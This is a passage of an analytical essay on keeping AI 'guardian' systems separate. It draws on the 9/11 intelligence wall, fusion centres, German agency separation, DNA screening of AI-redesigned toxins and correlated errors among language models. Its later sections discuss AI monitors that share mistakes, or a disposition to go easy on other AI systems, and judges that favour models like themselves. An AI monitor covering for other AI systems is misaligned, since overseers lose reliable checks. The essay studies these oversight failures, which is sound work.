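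Baum and colleagues also raise the possibility of keeping scrambled records of all DNA orders and dividing the old keys among trusted authorities, who would release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then trace the order an attacker had used. This is a sensible use of the technology, but it would also create a permanent record of the world's DNA orders that a few key-holders could open together. They would have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe, probably while an apparent one was under way.

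## What happened when separated security agencies missed an attack?

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the best-documented case of how a visible failure affects a boundary between agencies. For some years before them, rules kept American intelligence files away from prosecutors. The rules dated back to a scandal in which officials had collected citizens' secrets and used the information against them. After terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people in the attacks, much of the blame fell on this separation, and Congress reorganised a large part of the government within three and a half years.

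### How the wall went up

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had been both a police force and a domestic intelligence service since the 1930s. The 1947 law that created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave the new agency no police powers, so the FBI was unusual in that it could both spy on Americans and arrest them. Grewe (2004), in *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing*, a staff study for the commission that investigated the 2001 attacks, recounts how J. Edgar Hoover used these combined powers as FBI director. From 1956 to 1971 the bureau ran a covert programme against domestic organisations and eventually dissidents. It also tapped telephones unlawfully and spied on politicians whom Hoover wanted to discredit. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed much of this, including an anonymous letter that seemed to urge Martin Luther King to kill himself.

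Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. An ordinary search warrant requires probable cause to believe a crime has occurred. Under the new law, the FBI could instead go to a secret court and show that its target was an agent of a foreign power. Judges worried that investigators would use this route to get around ordinary warrants, so they came to require that foreign intelligence be the "primary purpose" of the surveillance, although the law did not contain the word "primary". If prosecutors seemed to be directing the surveillance, the secret court could end it and a trial judge could exclude the evidence.

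That test led to the wall. In 1994 the FBI caught Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and some Justice Department lawyers feared that prosecutors had been too closely involved in the case. The department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, which presented all warrant applications to the special court, wanted to decide what the FBI could tell prosecutors. Attorney General Janet Reno's procedures of July 1995 denied it that role, but it gained the role anyway. FBI agents asked the office for permission, and it usually advised them to say nothing. Prosecutors heard that the office would stop presenting applications in any case with too much contact between them and the FBI, which could not get the warrants without it. An FBI deputy director had also warned agents that unauthorised contact was a "career stopper".

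| Question | Written procedures, July 1995 | Practice by early 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Should the FBI tell prosecutors about signs of a serious crime? | Yes, it must | Usually only if the review office agreed |
| Can FBI intelligence agents talk to FBI criminal agents? | No restriction | Only with the special court's permission for surveillance linked to Osama bin Laden |
| Do the rules cover information from other agencies? | No | The National Security Agency (NSA) restricted all its counterterrorism reports |

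The NSA, which intercepts communications, restricted every report because sorting the sensitive ones from the rest was too much work. Three government reviews in three years found that officials were misapplying the 1995 procedures. In 1997 a working group had considered asking Reno to reissue them, but decided against it because a new memorandum would only repeat the same instructions. In late 2000 Reno twice rejected reforms because the offices involved, including the review office, did not all agree.

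The restriction and the authority of the office that administered it had both grown well beyond their written terms. The duty officer between the compute monitor and the threat responder could gain a veto in the same way if the guardians' operators needed the officer's signature for something else.

### Two missed chances

In January 2000 the CIA had photographs of a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur, among them Khalid al-Mihdhar. In June 2001 an FBI analyst showed three of the pictures to agents in New York who were investigating the bombing of the warship USS *Cole*. The agents asked why anyone had followed these people. The analyst had found NSA reports on the meeting, but they carried a restriction on sharing, so she told the agents she could not say more because of "the wall". A CIA analyst in the room knew much more, but nobody asked him and he did not volunteer it.

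On 22 August the FBI analyst learned that Mihdhar had entered the United States, most recently on 4 July. Her request for a search reached one of the *Cole* investigators, who wanted to join the search. She replied that the wall excluded criminal agents, and thought that he had to destroy his copy of the request. She already had permission to share the NSA material with criminal agents, but did not tell him. Two weeks later Mihdhar helped hijack the airliner that hit the Pentagon.

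The other case concerned Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying and wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers detained him in Minnesota on 16 August. FBI headquarters ordered the local office not to open a criminal case, because it thought this might make the special court less willing to grant a warrant. Headquarters then decided it could not link Moussaoui to a foreign power, and gave up on getting a warrant from the special court. The local agents were now free to ask prosecutors about an ordinary warrant to search his laptop, but all the witnesses later said they had not thought of it.

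Attorney General John Ashcroft called the wall "the single greatest structural cause" of the attacks, the Los Angeles Times' *Fingers Point at an Intelligence 'Wall'* reported in April 2004. He blamed the 1995 documents in particular. Grewe found that those documents did not govern the Mihdhar information or the central decision about Moussaoui, and that no legal barrier kept the *Cole* investigator out of the search. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Wall* notes that Grewe's monograph was the only one of the commission's four staff monographs to remain unpublished. The government declassified it years after Congress had acted.

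The evidence supports a weaker claim than Ashcroft's. People did avoid talking to each other because they believed in a wall, and the rules were partly to blame, since they were vague enough for nervous agents to read them broadly. But some of the trouble was inside the FBI, and merging it with another agency would not have fixed that. According to a staff statement that Salon (2004) published, the FBI lacked an adequate ability "to know what it knew".

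### The reorganisation

Congress changed the surveillance law first. The Patriot Act of October 2001 required only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. The special court still rejected key parts of the Justice Department's new rules for sharing information. The department filed the first appeal ever made against a ruling of that court, and won in November 2002.

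In the same month, President George W. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act. The act combined 22 agencies and 200,000 employees into one department, by the Hoover Institution's count. The department did not include the FBI and the CIA, whose failures had done the most to prompt the reform.

The 9/11 Commission, which reported in July 2004, thought the underlying problem was that nobody had been in charge of the case. It said that phrases such as "information sharing" described "the symptoms, not the disease". It did find that officials risked punishment for sharing too much information but not for sharing too little. But its main proposals were a national intelligence director with power over budgets and senior appointments, and a National Counterterrorism Center that would pool intelligence and plan joint operations. In the report's example, which closely follows Mihdhar's journey, the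 NSA learns that a suspect is travelling to Kuala Lumpur. The centre then assigns tasks to the CIA, the FBI and the border authorities, and tracks the results.

The commission admitted that such a centre "may concentrate too much power in one place", and wanted the centre's authority defined by law or executive order. Congress created both institutions in December 2004 through the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, but gave the Director of National Intelligence less control over money and appointments than the commission had wanted. The act also protected the authority of the departments that own most of the agencies, and barred the head of the centre from directing the execution of operations. It therefore combined information and some planning, but mostly kept operators and the authority to act separate.

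Even so, the agencies missed another plot. On Christmas Day 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, but the bomb did not work properly. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria, and the centre had access to that warning and to other intelligence about a plot, but no analyst connected them. The Weekly Standard (2010) complained seven months later that the agencies still had no "integrated repository of terrorism data".

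Partly because the coordinating centre had missed that plot, new guidelines in 2012 let it copy whole databases from other agencies and keep records about Americans for up to five years. Previously, it had to discard such records within 180 days unless it found a link to terrorism. The centre's job was still counterterrorism, but it could now hold information about a great many people with no link to terrorism.

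Wider sharing also made a single leak more damaging. After 2001, the State Department made its diplomatic cables available on a military network so other agencies could use them. In 2010, the army analyst Chelsea Manning copied about 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks. The department then cut off the network's access to the cables.

### Fusion centres

Fusion centres are a smaller version of the same thing. They are offices, usually run by a state or a large city, where police and other public agencies pool information. According to the ACLU's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark*, this includes information about private citizens, which the centres share with the federal government and often with companies. The centres began with federal grants as a way to share terrorism information, and there are now about 80.

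Most of them soon took on "all crimes" and many took on "all hazards", which includes floods and chemical spills. They did so because terrorist plots are rare in most states and governors want the analysts they pay for to have enough work. Torin Monahan and Neal Palmer reviewed press coverage of the centres in a 2009 article in *Security Dialogue* and found recurring worries that the centres were ineffective, were expanding beyond their original mission, and violated civil liberties.

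In 2012 a Senate subcommittee published a harsher assessment, summarised in Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*. The subcommittee's investigators read more than 600 unclassified reports from about a year of the centres' work. They found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to stop an active plot. One report was about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, and others were about citizens who spoke at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting. Officials could not say how much the programme had cost, and their estimates of the federal share ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion.

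The Department of Homeland Security replied that the investigation was outdated and inaccurate, and ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. The subcommittee's parent committee denounced the report and credited the centres with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". The department had a fair point, because reports sent to Washington are a poor measure of how much the centres help local detectives. But defending the centres for their help with ordinary police work also means accepting that their mandate has changed.

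In November 2011 the Illinois fusion centre reported that someone in Russia had hacked into a local water company and destroyed a pump. In fact, a contractor on holiday in Russia had logged in at the company's request, months before the pump burned out. His user name was in the log, but nobody had telephoned him. The report did little harm beyond embarrassing the centre, because a fusion centre cannot retaliate, but an automated threat responder that received the same alert might have been able to retaliate.

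### One centre or several?

In *Restructuring the Intelligence Community*, Lederman argues for consolidation on the grounds that the agencies could not work as a whole because their structure was a Cold War relic "with no one in charge", and that the government had no effective way to plan counterterrorism operations. The 9/11 Commission also pointed to a shortage of staff. By 2004, at least five bodies were analysing terrorism or preparing to, and the country did not have enough skilled analysts and linguists for all of them.

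Its best-known critic was the federal judge Richard Posner. In *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), he argued that hindsight made the missed clues look far more obvious than they had been, and that some surprise attacks will succeed however a government arranges its agencies. He also argued that a new layer at the top would slow information down and suppress competing views. The commission had responded to the attack by recommending unity, but Posner wanted a further division, with a domestic intelligence service outside the FBI.

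The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design* points out that the idea of a new intelligence chief had been "floating around for years" before the attacks, so it could not have come from studying the plot. The idea was available, concrete and highly visible. It may still be a good idea, but its timing suggests that the attacks created a political opportunity for it more than they provided evidence for it.

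*The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (O'Connell, 2006) examines how both the agencies and the congressional committees overseeing them are structured. Overlap can help or hurt in both, as it can among guardians. Congress unified the agencies much more than it unified its own oversight, and a decade after the attacks the Hoover Institution called that oversight the least reformed part of the intelligence system.

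The 2002 dispute over Iraq's weapons is some of the best evidence for keeping several analysts. The CIA believed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges, correctly thought the tubes were for rockets. Separate analysis had produced the right answer, but the government did not act on it and went to war.

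James Clapper, who became Director of National Intelligence in 2010, accepted that databases and access to them needed streamlining but defended overlapping analysis, saying, "One man's duplication is another man's competitive analysis." In a similar arrangement, several guardians would read shared records and reach independent conclusions. This would protect against one system's mistake better than it would protect privacy.

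### The Director's office shrinks

The 9/11 Commission imagined a director with "a relatively small staff of several hundred people". By January 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) employed just under 2,000, according to Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025). That August, ODNI (2025) announced that it would shrink by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year. It still described itself as the central hub of the intelligence system.

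The cuts went further in 2026. In June, President Trump said he might want to close the office altogether (CBS News, *Trump says he wants Bill Pulte to "start the process" of shrinking intelligence office*, 2026). Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* that a senior official had been placed on leave and that staff were apparently returning to their home agencies. Between the start of June and 23 July, the office lost about 200 more people, leaving it at little more than half its size at the start of Trump's second term (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Senator Tom Cotton had earlier proposed a limit of 650 full-time staff (Suciu, *Fifth Round of Layoffs at ODNI Under Acting Director*, 2026), close to what the commission had in mind.

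The direction then partly reversed. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) relays a report that Jay Clayton, director since August, wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the 18 intelligence agencies. *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that in November Clayton was asking some of the staff who had been sent away to come back.

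A president who dislikes a coordination layer can therefore shrink it quickly. But the cuts did not restore the separation between agencies that existed in 2001. The Department of Homeland Security, the fusion centres and the looser surveillance test all remain. Mike Casey, who used to run the office's counterintelligence centre, told KRDO that officials "haven't really rethought the things it does, they've just fired people". Dismissing coordinators does not return their authority to separate agencies or delete the records those agencies have already exchanged.

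### Police and spies in Germany

West Germany's founders had a worse precedent than Hoover, because the Gestapo had been both a secret intelligence service and a police force that could arrest anyone. In April 1949 the Allied military governors allowed the new state an office to collect information on subversion, provided it had no police authority. Federal law still forbids attaching the domestic intelligence service to a police agency, and bars the service from arresting people or giving the police orders. The jurist Christoph Gusy summarizes the principle as meaning that whoever knows almost everything should not be allowed to do everything, and vice versa.

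German agencies have also missed attacks. Three of the pilots in the September 11 attacks had lived in Hamburg. A neo-Nazi cell murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007, and the authorities did not discover the cell until 2011. In December 2016 a man whom several agencies already knew to be dangerous drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market. The government responded to such threats by increasing cooperation between agencies. It opened a joint counterterrorism centre in 2004, where police and intelligence officers meet but remain in their own agencies and keep their own powers, and it started a shared database in 2007. After the Berlin attack the interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, proposed replacing the intelligence services of the 16 states with a federal one, but the states refused.

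The Federal Constitutional Court also limited the sharing. In 2013 it accepted the database in principle but found parts of the law unconstitutional. It held that police and intelligence services generally may not exchange personal data, and that exceptions need an important public interest and a clear legal basis. In 2020 it struck down part of a later provision that let agencies mine the database for new connections.

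The German division lasted because it was set out in public statutes, citizens could challenge its erosion in court, the states wanted to keep their own agencies, and many Germans remembered the Gestapo or the East German Stasi. The American wall had much less support like this because it consisted largely of memoranda, secret court orders and habits that even senior FBI officials misunderstood. The German division still weakened, especially in how it separated information. Its firmest part is the separation of authority to act, which prevents the service with the widest surveillance from arresting anyone.

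### After a guardian's first miss

Suppose the epidemic plotters infect a few hundred people, and an inquiry finds that each of the three guardians had a weak signal. The signals fit together in hindsight, and a minister can promise to connect the systems by the end of the month. Anyone who wants to keep them separate has to defend that position to the families of identifiable victims.

Connecting separate systems would also do harm, but the harm would appear later and be harder to see than a missed attack. The Department of Homeland Security was created 14 months after the September 11 attacks, but the Senate's findings on fusion centres were not published until 11 years after them. Hoover's covert programme ran for 15 years, and the Church Committee described it in full only after it had ended. People who appear in a file for no good reason seldom find out, so they cannot press for agencies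 to be separated as bereaved families can press for them to be merged.

Designers could prepare for that moment by adopting referral rules before any attack and penalising wrongful silence as well as wrongful disclosure. An inquiry would then first ask whether the existing rules had allowed the guardians to share what they knew, as Grewe asked about the FBI. With good logs, investigators might answer that question in days, before a legislature had voted. If the rules had allowed sharing, the remedy is to make the guardians follow them, and a merger would add authority without addressing the cause.

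The analogy has limits. The wall divided investigators by the purpose of their inquiry, and both sides were often after the same terrorists, whereas guardians divided by function look for different threats. Guardians also have no careers to protect, but a developer could accidentally reproduce the FBI's caution by training a screener with heavy penalties for disclosing a customer's record and none for withholding one that mattered.

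A more serious difference is that AI systems could be combined much faster than human agencies. Separate buildings, habits and computer systems slow agency mergers for years, and they kept much of the American separation in place after the law had changed. Operators could connect three guardian systems in an afternoon. They could disconnect them just as fast, but a model trained on the pooled records would keep some of what it had learned.

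The United States also survived the attack its agencies missed, held an inquiry and argued about the results for 20 years. A guardian is meant to prevent events after which any of this might be impossible. The pressure to merge guardians would therefore have to come from smaller attacks and near misses, which are easier to exaggerate than an attack everyone saw. For example, the Illinois water pump failure would have been a persuasive near miss until someone called the contractor and learned that there had been no attack.

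## Can a narrow threat detector stay narrow when opponents adapt?

A guardian's mandate can also grow through routine maintenance, without a disaster. An adaptive adversary studies a defence and changes method to defeat it, so the people who run the defence have to keep changing it too. In biosecurity, for example, developers have already had to rewrite DNA screening software after researchers showed that AI-designed sequences could get past it.

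### From a list to an opponent's plans

A list of dangerous DNA sequences identifies threats by their sequence, but the harm comes from their function, which is what the DNA would do in a living cell. If an opponent can change the sequence and keep the function, the screener's operators need software that predicts function.

Even perfect predictions would leave many cases undecided, because doctors use botulinum toxin as a medicine and vaccine developers need pieces of dangerous viruses. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that the risk depends on who is ordering, what they order and why, so the operators also have to judge intent. Opponents who know this will try to look like ordinary customers. The operators will then want to know the opponents' plans, including which suppliers the opponents think are careless.

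| What the operators model | Question about an order | Information they need |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Does it match a listed sequence? | The order and the list |
| Function | What would it do in a cell? | Biological models and laboratory results |
| Intent | Why does this customer want it? | Identity, employer, research record and other orders |
| Plans | What will this opponent try next? | Contacts, finances, other purchases and what the opponent knows about the screener |

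The reasoning becomes more general at each step. Matching requires only comparing letters, predicting function requires biology, and judging intent also requires some understanding of careers, companies and lying. Anticipating plans is harder still, because the opponent is also trying to anticipate the operators. The operators can stop at any step, but they then have to accept the threats they will miss.

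### Thousands of redesigned toxins

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that screening software would no longer detect it. A small test confirmed that they could. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the test grew into a joint effort with DNA manufacturers and screening software developers. The main results are in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025).

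Researchers generated about 76,000 designs for 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. The variants that matter most are those that computer measures rated as more likely to work, and *ADAPT* (Palya and Nelson, 2026) reports that the weakest tool flagged 31% of these before its developers changed the algorithm and 99% afterwards. Two other tools started above 80% and reached 97–98%. After the fixes, all the tools together averaged 97%, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues).

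In this case, a narrow detector kept up with a new threat and stayed narrow. Its developers improved what it could recognise, but it still read the same orders and gave the same kind of answer. Horvitz imagined such fixes arriving in the background, like Windows updates, without disrupting anyone's work.

The 97% figure calls for some caution. The team did not make any of the proteins for this study, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful. Some of the team also develop the screening tools, and they were fixing a weakness they had already been shown. The result doesn't show how the tools would do against an opponent who had studied the fix.

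The risk from a 3% miss rate also depends on what companies do with the alarms. If an opponent sends 23 such orders, and each has an independent 3% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.97²³, or about 50%. On average, the orders also set off about 22 alarms. If each company refuses the flagged order but keeps no record of it, the opponent has an even chance of success. If somebody records the alarms under the customer's name, the plan will almost certainly fail. The screener uses the same knowledge of biology in both cases, and the difference comes from keeping data about customers.

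In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested four updated tools on short pieces of redesigned genes. Two of the tools could already detect pieces as short as 50 letters, the length at which the new American policy requires screening, and newer versions of the other two improved. These results and a laboratory study on harmless proteins suggested that the updated tools work against the design software now in wide use. But the tools would become ineffective if future software could design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Wittmann and colleagues expect that a screener would probably need to see other orders and information about the customer to judge short pieces of genes for such proteins.

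This shift from function to intent comes from people who build and test screening tools for a living. They made it because they found the limits of what a short piece of DNA can reveal, not because they wanted an excuse to watch customers.

### Viruses designed by a computer

In April 2025 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that existing AI tools could not design a virus from scratch. Five months later, researchers released the first working genomes written entirely by an AI. *Phage Therapy in Plant Disease Management* reports 16 viable viruses among them, all bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. *Science* published the study in August 2026.

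Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses* that the AI-designed viruses infect only the bacterium *E. coli* and are more than 90% similar to known ones. According to Palya and Nelson, ordinary screening can still recognise them. The developers of Evo 2, one of the models involved, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* notes that the model then performed poorly on proteins from human viruses.

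The experiment did not defeat a screener, and the debate is about what comes next. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, describes two extremes. Some people expect a superhuman AI to invent a virus that destroys civilisation, while others think designing viruses is so difficult that AI will add nothing to what the best human experts can do. Kaelber, who studies how viruses jump between species, argues that AI already beats experts at some design tasks but cannot invent entirely new viruses, and that an attacker still needs supplies that governments can control. On this view, the most important defence is the ability to fight pandemics of known viruses.

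If Kaelber is right, a screener with detailed information about the functions of existing viruses will be adequate for some time, though it is hard to say how long. Allison Berke of RAND, a research organisation, told Pappas that nobody has a good sense of how quickly the ability to design viruses is improving, and that American lawmakers seem to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants governments to build several layers of defence before such a demonstration occurs. The legal scholar Doni Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting access to training data that would teach a model to make viruses more contagious or deadly. That could slow opponents down without increasing the amount of information any screener has to examine.

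Regulators had begun to move toward screening sequences by function before the bacteriophage study. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that the 2024 American framework, since replaced, would have required screening from October 2026 for sequences known to contribute to disease, even if they did not come from a listed organism.

### What happened with bank fraud

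British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s to make stolen and copied cards harder to use in shops. Card industry figures show that face-to-face fraud in British shops fell from £219 million in 2004 to £99 million in 2008. Over the same years, fraud on purchases made without the card, mostly online or by telephone, rose from £151 million to £328 million, and total card fraud rose from £505 million to £610 million. Some of the increase came from the growth of online shopping, but criminals also moved to purchases that the chip did not protect.

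A chip proves only that the card is genuine. For online payments, banks relied more on software that models how each customer usually spends, and from which devices and places. Criminals increasingly persuaded customers to send the money themselves, for example by phoning them and pretending to be the bank. In these cases, the customer, the device and the password are all genuine. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, put losses from this kind of fraud at £460 million in 2023. To detect this fraud, a bank has to work out what the customer believes about the person receiving the money.

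The banks' authority grew later than their knowledge and data did. They generally had to complete a payment by the end of the next working day, but since October 2024 they have been able to delay a suspicious one for up to 72 hours longer. In the same month, new rules made banks refund most victims, which gave them a strong reason to use this power. The power to delay payments expanded their mandate, but it was public, it had a time limit, and the government had to change the law to grant it.

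### Do protective systems need general reasoning?

The last type of fraud suggests a more general difficulty for narrow guardians, which the computer engineer Wei Dai raised in 2019 during the discussion of Drexler's AI services. Dai felt that many services that reduce risk need high-level general reasoning, while many that increase it can be narrow technical problem-solvers. The harmful services would then probably arrive first, making a world of narrow services quite unsafe. Ngo had ended the critique of Drexler by favouring work to make such services more likely, but accepted Dai's point and withdrew that conclusion.

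Biology partly supports Dai. Kaelber notes that the most important AI tools for biological design are not chatbots, so stronger safeguards on general models would protect less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. But a system that screens customers has to understand people, which a protein-design model doesn't need to do. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid what country they were in while asking its Claude model for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. No biological model would recognise a hidden location as useful evidence.

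Some protective systems also need very little general reasoning. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) proposes small detectors that each cover one harmful function, such as the way a certain family of toxins damages cells. Each detector only has to decide whether it can confidently rule out its function, and if it can't, an expert looks at the order. Gavi describes Britain's mSCAPE programme, which analyses genetic material from samples and can pick up an unfamiliar pathogen without a list of what to look for. It detects an outbreak whatever the attacker intended, although people may already be ill by then. Vaccines and hospital beds also don't depend on understanding how an opponent thinks.

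Dai's point about timing is also dated. Anyone can now buy access to general-purpose models, so the operators of a protective service don't have to wait for general reasoning. But if they use it, their system is no longer narrow in the sense of knowing about only one subject. Whether it can still be narrow in some other sense depends on what its breadth consists of.

### Knowledge, data and authority

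A system can be broad in what it knows, what data it receives and what it may do. Drexler's translation example separated knowledge from the task, but a guardian's data and authority can also vary independently. A screener that knows a lot may read only DNA sequences and be allowed only to hold parcels, while a system that knows much less could read everybody's email and arrest people.

A detector can gain a great deal of knowledge without a wider mandate, as the 2025 software updates showed. It can even do so without anyone sending more data to a central office. Abel and colleagues propose that secure research institutions train the detectors and trusted DNA companies use them to screen their own orders. Palya and Nelson suggest that companies could instead convert each sequence into a list of numbers and send only those numbers to a central detector. They expect this to lose some accuracy,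 but operators could measure the loss and decide whether to accept it.

More data widens the screener's mandate, but its authority to act can stay fixed as long as it can only answer "pass" or "hold". Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. Such triggers would also help limit a guardian, because its operators could not invent a new response each time they received a new kind of evidence.

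Data and authority nevertheless tend to grow together, partly because collecting data often requires power over people. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends a central AI screening system that would detect split orders and model what the ordered sequences might do to human cells. It also recommends compulsory customer checks and reports of customers who fail them, as well as federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, with approval before purchase and tracking of later transfers. Each measure is reasonable if one accepts the threat, but together they would make a checker of DNA sequences part of a system that decides who may equip a laboratory.

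| Change | Knowledge | Data about people | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software updates after the 2025 study | Grows | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Small detectors for particular functions | Grows | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Comparing other orders and customer information | Grows | Grows | Unchanged at first |
| Belfer Center recommendations | Grows | Grows | Grows |
| British bank fraud controls | Grows | Grows | Grows later, by law |

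Judgments about intent also take more investigation to check than matches with a list. A biologist can check a match by looking at the sequence. Checking a suspicion about a customer's motives means telephoning the laboratory, asking an employer or searching for other purchases. The people who do this checking could therefore acquire the powers of investigators, even if the screener still gives only its two answers.

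The consequences of the same answer can also grow. A hold may at first delay a parcel by a day, but later it may lead to a report to the FBI or the loss of a research grant. An auditor who looked only at the software would miss this growth in its authority. The better test is to count the people each answer affects and track what happens to them.

Finally, opponents adapt to what a guardian is allowed to do as well as to what it can detect. If a screener can stop only parcels from commercial suppliers, a competent opponent will avoid those suppliers, and better detection won't help. The British criminals did something similar when they switched to payments that banks had to complete. Operators then have good grounds to ask for a new power, so a legislature should expect such requests and decide in advance what evidence it would accept.

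### What it costs to stay specialised

Abel and colleagues point out that developers can test small detectors rigorously against experimental data and more easily understand how they fail. But the detectors' false alarms add up. If 100 detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless orders, and their errors are independent, together they flag about 9.5%, so experts would have to review some 95,000 of every million harmless orders. A model that weighed all the evidence together might avoid most of that work, which is partly why Abel and colleagues expect screening to move towards more general models.

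Building the specialised knowledge is also slow and expensive. Palya and Nelson estimate that a five-year programme to define dangerous functions and then develop and test detectors for them would cost $65–80 million. That is $13–16 million a year, which is little for a government trying to prevent a pandemic but a lot for most DNA companies. Palya and Nelson do not expect even this programme to detect proteins that cause harm in entirely new ways.

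A broad model makes some of this much easier. In one case that Palya and Nelson cite, models trained on many biological functions could recognise new toxins after further training on only tens of examples. But a detector made this way keeps the broad model's other abilities, which it doesn't need. To avoid that, developers would have to train a small model separately, and their successors would have to make the same choice whenever a better general model appeared.

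One compromise is to screen every order with fast, simple tools and pass only the unresolved ones to a more powerful general model. If the simple tools cleared 99% of a million orders, the general model would process the other 10,000, and most customers' data would never reach it. However, those 10,000 would include nearly all the orders that anybody might refuse, so the general model would have a large influence on refusals even if its official role were only to advise.

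A general model can also be adapted faster. When a new threat appears, developers may need months to collect examples and validate another small detector, whereas operators of a general model might only have to change its instructions. Few officials would choose to wait while an opponent was already placing orders, and once the new instructions had worked, they would find it hard to justify paying for the specialised detector as well.

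## Are guardians built on the same model really separate?

The operators of the compute monitor and the threat responder would face the same choice as the screener's operators, and all three groups might end up using a general model. Few good ones exist, so they might well choose the same one. The three guardians would then be adapted copies of a single foundation model.

Building guardians on the same model could give them the same mistakes, dispositions or objective. Two guardians make the same mistake if, for example, both believe a forged letter from a university. They have the same disposition if both tend to do something nobody asked for, such as going easy on other AI systems. They have a common objective only if both choose their actions to bring about the same result, and would do their own jobs worse to achieve it. Evidence of a shared mistake is not evidence of a shared disposition,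 and evidence of a shared disposition is not evidence of a common objective.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests and on rating job applicants. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On a larger leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

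Other things being equal, having the same developer raised this agreement by only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more, even when different companies had made them. In the most extreme case, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

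They also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews, but about 20% received none. Some of them were presumably poor candidates, but several guardians could flag an honest researcher with an unusual background in much the same way.

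Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups.

They then had nine models mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. This is a problem for division by stage because a checker can pass a bad plan if it would have made the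 same mistake, even if it isn't trying to help the planner.

### How much a second monitor adds

The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. A monitor that can answer only "threat" or "no threat" has one way to miss a threat, so two monitors that miss the same threat always agree. Their operators need to know how often both miss the same threat.

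Suppose two monitors watch for the same threats and each misses a fraction *p* of them. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same threats. The fraction that both miss is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The table uses a miss rate of 5% for each monitor.

| Correlation between misses | Threats that both miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
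|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

If two monitors each miss 5% of threats and their misses are independent, one threat in 400 gets past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about one in 38 gets past both, so adding the second monitor only about halves the number of missed threats instead of dividing it by 20. To get back to one in 400 at that correlation, each monitor would have to miss only about 0.5% of threats, a tenth of its original rate.

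This calculation applies only when two guardians judge the same threat. Guardians divided by function mostly judge different threats, except where their mandates overlap or one checks another's work.

False alarms follow the same formula. In the earlier example with 10 million actors, the screener and the monitor each flagged 4% of innocent people, and a referral rule passed on the 16,000 whom both had flagged. If their false alarms had a correlation of 0.5, the rule would pass on 208,000. Officials might treat each of those double alarms as two independent pieces of evidence, when a quirk of the common model had set off both.

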